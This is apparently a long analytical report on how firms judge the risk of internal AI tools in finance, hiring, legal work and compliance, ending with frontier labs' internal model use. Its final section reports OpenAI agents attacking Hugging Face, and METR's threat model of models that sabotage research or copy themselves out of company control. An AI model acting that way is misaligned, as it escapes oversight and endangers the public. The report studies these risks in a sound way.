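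Banks may have other reasons to start with such tools. Kapireddy also called them "high reward" because they produce answers quickly, and early successes help executives win support for more ambitious projects. A bank could therefore begin with internal uses without having judged their risk. The panel's estimate that about 75% of AI uses at 50 large banks are internal also covers only the uses that the banks chose to announce.

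For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, including 203 financial technology firms and 149 traditional financial institutions. Four of the five AI uses that these firms most often piloted or already ran were in the back office. Process automation led with 79%, followed by software engineering and data visualisation at 75% each, and the management of data and knowledge came fifth at 69%. Customer support ranked fourth at 74%, almost level with software engineering.

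This is compatible with the banks' 75% because that figure is a share of uses, while the Cambridge survey counted firms. If a bank has 20 internal tools and one customer chatbot, 95% of its uses are internal, but a count of firms records the bank once under process automation and once under customer support. Neither count includes a risk rating.

### Materiality ratings in UK finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ask firms to rate the materiality of their AI systems. Their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), drew responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full survey, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as high materiality, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial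 firms* (2026). In the previous edition (Bank of England, 2024), they rated 62% of uses as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Systems rated high materiality | 16% | about 7% |
| Systems in operations and IT | about 22% | about 31% |
| Systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |

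The number of systems with a high rating rose, but their share of all reported systems more than halved, so the total must have more than doubled. Most of the growth was in systems that firms consider less important.

The growth of operations and IT, which is mostly internal work, explains little of the fall. Even if firms had rated no operations and IT systems as high in either year, the growth in these systems' share of all systems would have lowered the overall share rated high only from 16% to about 14%. The ratings of a few large firms may matter more. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all systems in 2026. If they rated 3% of their systems as high and the other firms rated 10% of theirs as high, the overall share would be 7%. The regulators also warn against comparing the years directly, because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed.

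In 2024 the Bank defined materiality as a rating of an AI use's impact, which could include the money at stake, the number of customers a model applies to, its importance for business decisions, and its potential effect on the firm's solvency and financial performance. Materiality is therefore different from risk, because a model used to decide most of a bank's loans has high materiality even if it almost never makes a mistake.

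By the same definition, a bank could correctly give the CV-screening tool a low rating, because the 20,000 applicants are not its customers and 200 wrongful rejections would hardly affect its solvency. The rating would be a misjudgement only if someone took it as a measure of the danger to applicants. This could easily happen if the bank also used materiality to decide how closely to check each system. It would then check the screening tool less, record fewer of the tool's errors and have less reason to raise the rating.

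### Built in-house or used in-house

The Bank's 2024 charts label AI uses "internal" or "external" according to who built the system. A tool that a firm buys for its own personnel department counts as external, although only employees use it. Third parties supplied 65% of AI uses in human resources, 64% in risk and compliance and 56% in operations and IT. The charts therefore can't show whether firms rate staff tools lower than customer-facing ones.

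In 2024 firms gave a high rating to about 16% of the systems they built and about 16% of those they bought. The 2026 figures imply that these shares fell to about 5.4% for in-house systems and 9.5% for third-party ones. Firms might rate their own systems lower because they feel more in control of them. Or they might be building many small tools for minor tasks and buying the systems they depend on most, in which case the lower ratings would be accurate.

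Firms say they understand the AI systems they build better than those they buy. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of systems developed in-house, while 24% claimed it for third-party systems, where 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. The difference is plausible because a developer can inspect the code and the training data. But the firms were rating their own knowledge, and a firm can understand how a system works without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

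This matters for the psychological explanation because people often operate tools they don't fully understand. Recruiters at a bank may feel in control of a CV-screening tool because they use it every day and can override it, even though the bank has only the vendor's account of how it scores applicants.

### Evidence that firms take internal uses seriously

Firms rate some internal uses of AI as highly material. In 2024, high-materiality uses were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance. Risk and compliance uses mainly serve the firm itself, for example by helping staff look for money laundering. Firms may rate these uses highly because of legal exposure, since a firm that misses money laundering can be fined. If so, the ratings fit the idea that firms scrutinise AI more when they could be held liable, an explanation that does not assume they misperceive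 risk.

The 2024 figures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, also suggest only a small difference between internal uses and others. Operations and IT accounted for around 30% of foundation-model uses and 25% of those rated high materiality. Firms rated 12% of all foundation-model uses as high materiality, which implies a rate of about 10% for those in operations and IT.

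In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms named loss of human oversight as a top risk of AI. Traditional institutions were more concerned about it than regulators were (60% against 42%). These results suggest that firms are not simply complacent, but the answers were about AI in financial services generally, and a firm could worry about the industry's AI while trusting its own. Optimistic bias would produce this combination, although the survey did not test for it.

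Firms are similarly cautious with AI agents. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms that completed the Bank's full survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. Another 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Agents for office productivity and coding were the most common. Only 16% of firms used agents to send customers automated messages, and no more than 9% used or planned to use them for any one sensitive task, such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

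This is some of the better evidence that firms consider internal uses safer, because it concerns what they have deployed rather than what they say about risk. A careful firm would make the same choices, since a payment sent to the wrong account is harder to reverse than a faulty draft. Firms may therefore be ranking these uses correctly.

### Policies without monitoring

In the Bank's full survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported leakage testing and periodic system reviews. So at least about 44% of firms had a policy but no ongoing monitoring. These firms may well have rated their systems' risk correctly, but without monitoring they would find it hard to notice a mistaken rating.

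Even fewer firms monitor for discrimination. In their summary of the Cambridge results in the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that about two thirds of financial firms do not monitor their AI for bias. Some of these firms may use AI only for work such as data visualisation, where bias against people hardly arises. But if a firm uses AI to choose staff or borrowers and does not check for bias, a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that there is none.

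The firms in the Bank's survey were answering their own regulators, so they had a reason to present themselves as well run. The finding that only half of them monitor their systems is therefore more credible than the finding that 94% have policies.

### AI tools that nobody has rated

A firm can rate only the systems it knows about, so none of these ratings cover shadow AI. According to Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026*, 36% of professionals in corporate legal, tax, compliance and similar departments use AI tools their employer has not authorised. The figure comes from a survey in March and April 2026 of 203 people in legal departments, 151 in tax, accounting and trade, and 50 in risk and compliance. The figure for all professionals surveyed was 34%, so people who help enforce a company's rules seem about as likely as professionals overall to use unauthorised AI tools.

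Fifty respondents are too few to say much about risk and compliance staff, since sampling error alone could move a figure of 36% by about 13 percentage points either way. Some respondents may also have hidden their use of unauthorised tools, which would make the figure too low. But the figure could also overstate the risk, because it may count a lawyer who asks a public chatbot for a synonym as well as one who pastes in a confidential contract.

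Thomson Reuters also has a commercial interest in the result. Zimick (2026), president of its division for corporate customers, cites the 36% in *Corporate Inaction on AI Casts a Long Shadow* to argue that these departments need "professional-grade" AI, which the company sells. This is a reason to be wary of her explanation that staff turn to shadow AI because employers are too slow to provide something better, though it does not make the figure wrong.

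For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian organisations that provide communications, energy or water services. Shadow AI was common at all but one, which had blocked unapproved tools early. One interviewee put usage at "close to 80 or 90% of people", and another admitted using it for a technical report. The interviewees described people chatting with public AI tools to draft, summarise or research, and none knew of any unapproved agents.

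Many of these managers could see at least part of what was happening. One organisation's logs showed large numbers of documents going into ChatGPT, and another's data loss prevention system raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. At a third, someone had breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information. Yet several interviewees played such incidents down. One called them "real benign stuff" and another said "the risk is minimal". Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that perceiving little harm influences how organisations respond, and one interviewee said that their organisation had not yet seen enough risk to justify drastic measures.

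This is close to what the psychological explanation predicts. Monitoring lets a company see the hazard, which is the upload, but not any harm that follows. If a competitor or an attacker later obtains the document, the company may never find out, or may not connect the leak with the chatbot. A thousand alerts with no known consequence could make uploads seem harmless.

The managers may also have been right. The researchers found no major incidents, and one interviewee said that only a few well-trained people could access the most sensitive systems. But the interviews don't show whether the managers had control or only felt they did. The researchers chose senior staff for their view of the whole organisation, not as a representative sample, so the study doesn't show how common these attitudes are.

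Some interviewees preferred monitoring to a ban because they expected a ban to push staff onto personal devices, where "we can't see it at all". If they are right, an organisation that bans public chatbots could record fewer incidents while its staff leak just as much data. New AI features in approved tools can also go unassessed. Interviewees described vendors switching on such features in software the organisation already used, so a risk rating can go out of date even if the organisation changes nothing.

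### Whether visibility causes concern

If low visibility makes people underrate danger, those who see more of their organisation's AI use should worry more. A widely circulated figure seems to confirm this. According to a paid press release on the website TechRound, 56% of British IT teams with full visibility of AI use named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with no visibility. The US figure was 59% for teams with full visibility, but the release gives no US figure for teams without it.

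The figures come from Heimdal, a cybersecurity company that commissioned a survey of 1,000 IT professionals, half British and half American, in May 2026. Heimdal's report presents the result as cause and effect: "Visibility raises concern rather than calming it." It then recommends Heimdal's own products for controlling AI tools and preventing leaks.

The difference could have other causes. Teams that already worry about leaks have more reason to buy monitoring software, so concern may lead to visibility. A past leak could also cause both the concern and the visibility. Suppose 70% of teams that have had a leak worry about another, compared with 20% of other teams, and visibility doesn't affect how much either group worries. Companies often install monitoring after a leak, so suppose 72% of the teams with full visibility have had one, but only 14% of those with none. Then 56% of the teams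 with full visibility will worry about leaks, compared with 27% of those with none, which matches the survey.

Heavy use of AI might have a similar effect. Heimdal reports that organisations using three or more named AI tools were nearly twice as likely to be very concerned as those using one or none. These organisations have more to worry about and may also have more reason to track what their staff do.

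The measure of visibility is also weak, because respondents rated their own visibility, and Heimdal acknowledges that such ratings almost always overstate it. The Australian interviews show that managers can watch data leave the organisation without worrying. To test whether visibility causes concern, a company could give a random half of its departments a monthly report on their staff's AI use, and ask all department heads to estimate the risk before and after.

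Heimdal's survey also found that executives were more confident than the people who run the systems. In the United States, 29% of executives and 7% of mid-level practitioners said AI risk was under control. In Britain, the figures were 18% and 11%. A simple version of the psychological explanation predicts the opposite, as it does for NASA's engineers and managers.

Heimdal describes both gaps as statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001 for Britain and one of 0.029 for the United States. The American gap is three times as large, so it should have the lower p-value unless the groups differed greatly in size. Heimdal may have swapped the two values. It also advises companies to trust the practitioners' view, although it acknowledges in its notes on method that the survey cannot show which group is closer to the truth.

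### Comparing ratings with tests

Surveys can show how firms rate the risk of their AI, what worries them and how much of their own AI use they say they can see, but not whether their risk ratings are too low. Reasonable but patchy evidence suggests that firms consider internal uses less risky, which supports only the first claim in the psychological explanation.

To test the second claim, researchers could sample 50 internal and 50 customer-facing systems that firms had rated as low risk. Assessors would then measure each system's errors and estimate the harm. If 15 of the internal systems and five of the customer-facing ones deserved a higher rating, firms would seem to underrate the risk of internal systems more often, since chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one in 80 such studies. If 15 of each group deserved a higher rating, firms would be underrating the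 risk of AI in general, and there would be no need for a separate theory about internal use.

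## Case records from HR, legal and control functions

Unlike surveys, court filings and news reports can sometimes show what happened when a particular internal AI tool went wrong, including who bore the consequences and who noticed the error. Occasionally they also record what the organisation believed beforehand, but more often they describe only what it did, and readers have to infer what it believed.

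How an error is discovered depends largely on whom it affects. HR errors mostly affect applicants and employees, who have few ways to discover them. An error in a legal document can reach a court, where the opposing side has a reason to look for it. An error by a control function affects everyone who relies on its checks, and may go unnoticed until something else fails.

### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

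In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to read CVs and rate each candidate from one to five stars. Dastin reported this for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), citing five people who knew about the project. The team trained the programs on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), it emerged in 2015 that the ratings for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

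The programs marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. These details come from the same Reuters report, quoted by the blog Superpunch (2018). A program can therefore discriminate by sex without being given a candidate's sex, because ordinary words can indicate it. Amazon made the programs neutral towards the terms it had found, but could not be sure they would not learn to discriminate using others. It had abandoned the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

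If recruiters had acted on the scores, the errors would have harmed women. But Amazon's specialists found the fault while the tool was still a trial, and the company dropped it when it could not be sure of fixing it. This gives the psychological explanation little support. The reports show that Amazon hoped to automate its search for talent, but not how risky its managers thought this was. The claim that Amazon assumed the tool was safe because it was internal is therefore an inference.

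The public learned of the bias about three years after Amazon did, and only because people with inside knowledge talked to a reporter. A company that quietly dropped a similar tool, or never tested the one it used, would leave no public trace.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells HR software to more than 11,500 organisations, whose recruiters use it on their own applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and that all of them rejected him. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

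One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, then compares them. It reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless it cannot give a score. Another, Spotlight, also measures how well an application fits a job, and a third, Fetch, suggests past applicants to recruiters.

The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group more than others. They do not have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate, and the judge has rejected claims that it did. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, describes most of the main rulings. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* and Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* cover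 others from the summer of 2026.

| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The plaintiffs may sue Workday as an agent of the employers that use its tools |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over may join a nationwide age claim |
| May 2026 | Workday may keep its bias tests confidential and need not obtain its customers' applicant data |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law may proceed, but a new race-based theory and a claim against Workday as a direct employer may not |
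| July 2026 | Workday may not appeal immediately against a ruling that allows the age claim, and it does not possess its customers' applicant data |

The 2024 ruling distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because the software takes no part in the decision. The plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

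None of the claims has been proven yet. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse a wider class action and to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that, for the overwhelming majority of those people, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Workday has also argued that federal age law gives job applicants no right to bring disparate-impact claims, a view that two federal appeals courts share, according to HR Dive.

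### What Workday and its customers believed

Workday told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it does not "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" how likely applicants are to succeed. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the court compared this with Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". Neither statement is good evidence of what Workday's managers believed about the risk of their tools, because companies have a reason to promise a lot in advertising and to admit little in court.

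Workday also says that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. They may make the final choice, but so did people in the University of Washington's hiring experiment, who followed severely biased recommendations about nine times in ten. On the legal question, the judge similarly held that a tool can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically.

The record contains little about what the employers believed. They may have assumed that Workday had checked for bias, since Workday says in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias. Workday describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a similar split over evidence in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday said it did not control its customers' applicant data, while some of the third parties that received subpoenas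 told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The documents show that responsibility was unclear. It is an inference, but if employers and vendors each expect the other to check a tool, both could feel that someone is managing the risk.

Better evidence may emerge from Workday, which hires with the AI tools it sells. In May 2026 the court ordered it to produce documents about its own workforce, which the judge considered relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities.

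### Why rejected applicants rarely find out

Rejection is the usual result of a job application, so an applicant learns very little from it. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications.

Even 100 rejections are hard to interpret. If every application had the average chance of an offer, about 7.6%, only one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. If each had a 1% chance, 37% of applicants would be. An applicant can't tell whether a biased tool, a cautious recruiter or strong competition made the chance so low.

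Workday also points out in its defence that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any argument that the rejections themselves are evidence of AI use, but it is poor evidence that the features are harmless. If employers without the feature rejected 92% of older applicants and employers with it rejected 96%, the feature would halve an older applicant's chance of success, yet nearly everyone would still report rejection from both kinds of employer.

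Detecting such a difference requires success rates by age for many applicants. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they had obtained did not include it. An applicant who suspects the tool has neither a comparison group nor test results, because employers hold their applicants' records in separate, password-protected accounts and Workday's bias tests remain confidential.

Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, could make it easier for job applicants to see their scores. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the case tests whether AI scoring tools fall under the American law on consumer reports, which gives people the right to see and dispute reports that employers use against them. An applicant with those rights might spot that a tool had overlooked a qualification, but would still need other people's scores to show bias.

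### Employment systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in which AI systems can be high-risk. A low internal risk rating for recruiting software does not change this classification.

The duties for these systems do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

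One of the postponed duties is to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. Many applicants now have to guess whether a tool was used. The duty would let them know that, but not whether the tool had made a mistake.

### False citations that reach a court

Lawyers use AI to research and draft documents. A draft is internal until someone sends it out, and until then the only harm from a false citation is the time it takes to correct. Once a lawyer files the document, the client's case may suffer, the opponent has to search for decisions that do not exist, and the lawyer may face a penalty. Judges and opponents can look up a citation, so these errors are much easier to prove than a wrongful rejection.

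In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known case, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had trouble finding federal cases with their limited research subscription. When the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

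The judge found that the lawyers who stood by a false citation had acted in bad faith, by "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. Their conduct does not prove that they trusted the tool too much, because someone who avoids checking an answer may suspect that it is wrong. The psychological explanation does not cover that suspicion.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the total is not a count of failures by law firms or legal departments.

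However, organisations do appear in the record. In a 2026 case, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service in England cited a decision that did not exist. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". If the report is right, an AI error can enter an organisation's work even if nobody there opens a chatbot, through a tool that would not have been on its list of approved AI tools.

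### A law firm with strict rules

Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) gives more detail about prior precautions. It is a letter in which the large New York law firm apologised to a judge for an emergency motion it had filed in a bankruptcy case nine days earlier, on 9 April 2026. The motion contained AI hallucinations and other errors.

The firm's office manual already required lawyers to check every citation independently. Before using generative AI, they also had to complete two training modules, which warned about invented citations and told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm tracked who had completed them. Those preparing the motion did not follow the rules, and the firm's separate citation review missed the errors. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed them out about a week after the filing.

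These rules are evidence that Sullivan & Cromwell knew of the hazard and took it seriously. If the firm misjudged anything, it was how well its safeguards worked. In its letter, the firm describes them as "clear and rigorous" and as designed to prevent exactly this situation. But it was writing to a judge after a public failure and had good reason to stress its precautions. It is plausible that its partners felt sure of the safeguards before April, but the letter does not prove it.

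Tracking the training could still have given the firm a false sense of control. Training records show which lawyers finished a course, but not how many check their citations when rushing to prepare for an emergency hearing. The firm could have measured that by sampling past drafts and looking up every citation.

Another firm found the errors in this motion by reading it closely. No other firm reads an internal memo that advises managers on whether they may dismiss someone. If the memo relies on an invented case, part of the harm falls on the dismissed employee, who may never see it.

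### Confidentiality and privilege

An employee can also cause legal trouble by using a chatbot even when its answer is good. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court when their purpose is legal advice. If a manager pastes a lawyer's memo into a public chatbot and asks for a summary, an opponent in a lawsuit may argue that the memo is no longer privileged because the manager shared it with an outsider. The opponent may also demand the chatbot conversation.

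i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged. Other courts may decide differently, and the answer could depend on whether a lawyer directed the work or whether the company's contract with the chatbot's provider protected its data. The employer bears this kind of error, which may surface only years later when an opponent asks for documents. Staff who type freely into a chatbot perhaps think of it as private, but this too is an inference from what they do.

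In the Workday case, by contrast, privilege kept bias test results confidential. The court accepted that Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and that the tests were done to provide legal advice. Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at Duane Morris, conclude that companies should have their lawyers direct bias testing so that it stays privileged.

This is sensible advice for a defendant, but it could also make harm less visible inside the company. The court gave weight to the fact that Workday had not intended the results for business use, so a company that wants the same protection has a reason to keep test results away from the recruiters and engineers who could act on them. Those people might then go on thinking the tool is fair while the company's lawyers know it is not. Strydom adds that employers cannot count on a vendor's tests to defend their own hiring decisions.

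### When two checks share one model

Control functions use AI for work such as flagging suspicious payments, reviewing risk assessments and picking out unusual entries in accounts. If the AI misses something, the harm falls on whoever the check was supposed to protect. A tool that helps check other tools can also spread its mistakes. If a compliance department uses one model to review the risk assessments of 30 AI tools, and the model consistently misses one type of risk, all 30 ratings could be too low.

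Companies often rely on two checks so that one can catch what the other misses. This works best when the checks fail for different reasons. If each check misses 10% of faults, the first will miss 100 out of 1,000. The second will then miss about 10 of those 100 if the checks are independent, but it may miss far more, say 50, if both rely on the same model.

| | Independent checks | Checks that rely on one model |
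|---|---|---|
| Faults the first check misses | 100 | 100 |
| Share of these that the second check also misses | 10% | 50% |
| Faults that both checks miss | 10 | 50 |
| Joint miss rate | 1% | 5% |

A company that wrongly assumes its checks are independent expects ten faults to get through when the true number is 50. It would underestimate the remaining risk fivefold, even if it had measured each check accurately.

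Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem. The second check could miss 50 of the 100 faults that the first missed and 50 of the 900 that the first caught, and it would still miss only 10% of the 1,000 overall. The company has to run the same planted faults through both checks and count how many get past both.

A less accurate second check may then be better. If a person working without the model misses 30% of faults, independently of the first check, only 30 of the 1,000 get past both checks. Two checks that share the model let 50 through, although each is much more accurate than the person's.

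Companies can create this dependence without noticing. HR might use an AI assistant to write the risk assessment for its CV-screening tool, and compliance might use the same assistant, perhaps inside another vendor's product, to review the assessment. People can share failures too, for example when a reviewer reads a colleague's conclusion first and simply agrees with it.

### Few public failures in control functions

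Few failures of AI inside compliance, risk or audit departments are public. The nearest documented case is Sullivan & Cromwell's review of citations, a second check that missed errors the first should have caught. It is not evidence that a shared model caused the failure, because the reviewers may not have used AI. They also missed errors that people seem to have made, so the review may have been weak in general.

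The shortage of cases could mean that such failures are rare, but they would also be hard to detect. A money launderer the model fails to flag looks like an ordinary customer, and a risk assessment is still recorded as reviewed when the model overlooks a flaw in it. A firm that discovers the mistake has little reason to publish it. The concern about control functions therefore depends mostly on calculations about shared failures and on experiments with reviewers.

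There is also little public evidence of what control departments believed about these tools before using them. British financial firms' materiality ratings suggest that the firms did not regard AI in risk and compliance as trivial, but the ratings do not show how many faults the firms expected the tools to miss.

### Comparing the tools with people

People make mistakes too, so an AI tool with a high error rate may still improve on what it replaces. After the faulty motion, Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed its other filings in the case. Its letter lists corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion and 21 in five other documents. The firm does not believe AI caused the errors in the other documents, and it describes nearly all of them as clerical or non-substantive. Errors of that kind, such as a wrong page number, are usually less serious than an invented case.

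The same argument applies to shared failures. Suppose the company in the example above had two human reviewers who each missed 25% of faults. If they worked independently, about 63 of 1,000 faults got past both. Replacing them with two AI checks that share a model would reduce this to 50. The company would be safer, but much less safe than if only ten got through. The human reviewers may also have shared blind spots. If the second missed half of what the first had missed, 125 faults got through, and the AI would be a larger improvement.

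A fair comparison gives the tool and the people the same cases, with known answers, and counts the errors of each. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which AI tools for legal research hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Court cases cannot provide such a rate. Newer tools may well do better, and judging whether the tested tools were worse than junior lawyers would require the lawyers' error rate on the same cases.

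Average error rates don't show how errors are distributed among people. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 25% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in a million. If they all use the same tool with the same settings, and it scores her CV the same way each time, the chance is 25%. Switching from human recruiters to the tool would leave the average error rate unchanged but shut some good applicants out of all ten employers. Workday's tools may be less uniform than this. The company says that two different firms built the disputed features, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer configures them.

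A company can rate a tool's risk too low even when the tool makes fewer mistakes than people. If recruiters would wrongly reject 30% of good applicants and the tool rejects 25%, the company has a good reason to use the tool. But a manager who believes the tool rejects only 2% may skip checks that would have improved it.

### Why case records cannot give error rates

Calculating an error rate requires the number of errors and the number of occasions on which an error could have occurred. Case records include only some of the errors and don't count the occasions. Charlotin's database contains 2,334 decisions, but nobody has counted the documents written with AI from which those cases arose. If there were one million documents, about 0.2% of them led to a recorded case, and if there were ten million, about 0.02% did.

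Charlotin includes a decision in his database only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions that he judges individually. The database therefore omits false citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected before the judge commented. Its coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to obtain there, so differences between countries would partly reflect how easy it is to obtain that information.

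Trends are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. He may well be right about the models. If lawyers and litigants used AI more during the year, as seems likely, the number of cases per AI-assisted document fell even faster than the total.

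But part of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. The database contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. If the quarterly counts go by decision date, and decisions were spread evenly over the second quarter, courts had made about 1,630 of the decisions in the November total by that day, so roughly one in ten was still missing from the database. The fourth quarter had 117 cases up to late November. At the same rate, the whole quarter would have only about 200, and such a sudden drop suggests that more cases will turn up.

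Case counts are also a poor way to compare departments. *Mobley v. Workday* counts as one case even though more than 15,000 people have joined it, while a single invented citation can add a case to Charlotin's database. Legal work could look far more error-prone than hiring just because its errors are easier to prove. A judge can check a citation in minutes, but after nearly four years of litigation no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

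## Frontier laboratories' use of their own models

The case records from HR and legal departments mostly left it unclear what anyone had believed about the risk beforehand. Frontier laboratories leave a fuller record because they have published a good deal about the dangers of their own models. Unlike staff at a bank or a law firm, their staff may work with a model more capable than any the public can use, and may be using it to build its successor.

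### How the laboratories' internal use differs

Frontier laboratories use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe three features of this internal use. The model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version. Certain employees, or other AI systems, may have privileged access to it. The laboratory can use it for its most valuable work, especially AI research, which involves access to code and computing resources.

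Laboratories have good reasons to omit some safeguards from the models they use internally. A researcher testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack will learn little if a filter blocks every attempt. But omitting safeguards makes the public version's safety record poor evidence about the internal version. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company measured how often a model tried to compromise the computer systems around it during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. If the public version did this in one run out of 10,000, the internal version could do it in one out of 100.

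Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September 2026 the share was over 90%, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

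The 26% is the weaker figure because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A share of code also doesn't show who made the important decisions, but the volume of code affects how much of it people can review. According to Infobae, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If reviewing an engineer's daily output took one hour in 2024, reading all of it at the same speed would now take over 45 hours. Engineers must therefore check most of it by other means, such as automated tests or other AI systems.

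### METR's argument about testing before release

Many products mainly endanger the people who use them, so it makes sense to test them before sale. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which the non-profit evaluator published in January 2025, argues that frontier AI is different. Many laboratories' safety policies concentrated on testing models before public release, much as carmakers crash-test cars. This would be adequate if the danger came mostly from malicious customers or mass use. But a powerful model can also harm the public while it is still inside the company:

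- Criminals or foreign governments may steal its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and run it themselves.
- Employees may misuse it, or a few people may decide in secret how to use it.
- It may pursue goals that nobody intended, and sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model in January, its staff start using it in February, and testers examine it in May before a release in June. Even a perfect test in May cannot prevent harm in February, March or April. If the laboratory never releases the model, a policy that requires testing only before release does not apply.

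METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, along with better security, internal monitoring and disclosure. It treats theft as a special case because the danger begins as soon as the weights exist. A company can end the risk of internal misuse if it stops using the model, but someone could still steal the weights.

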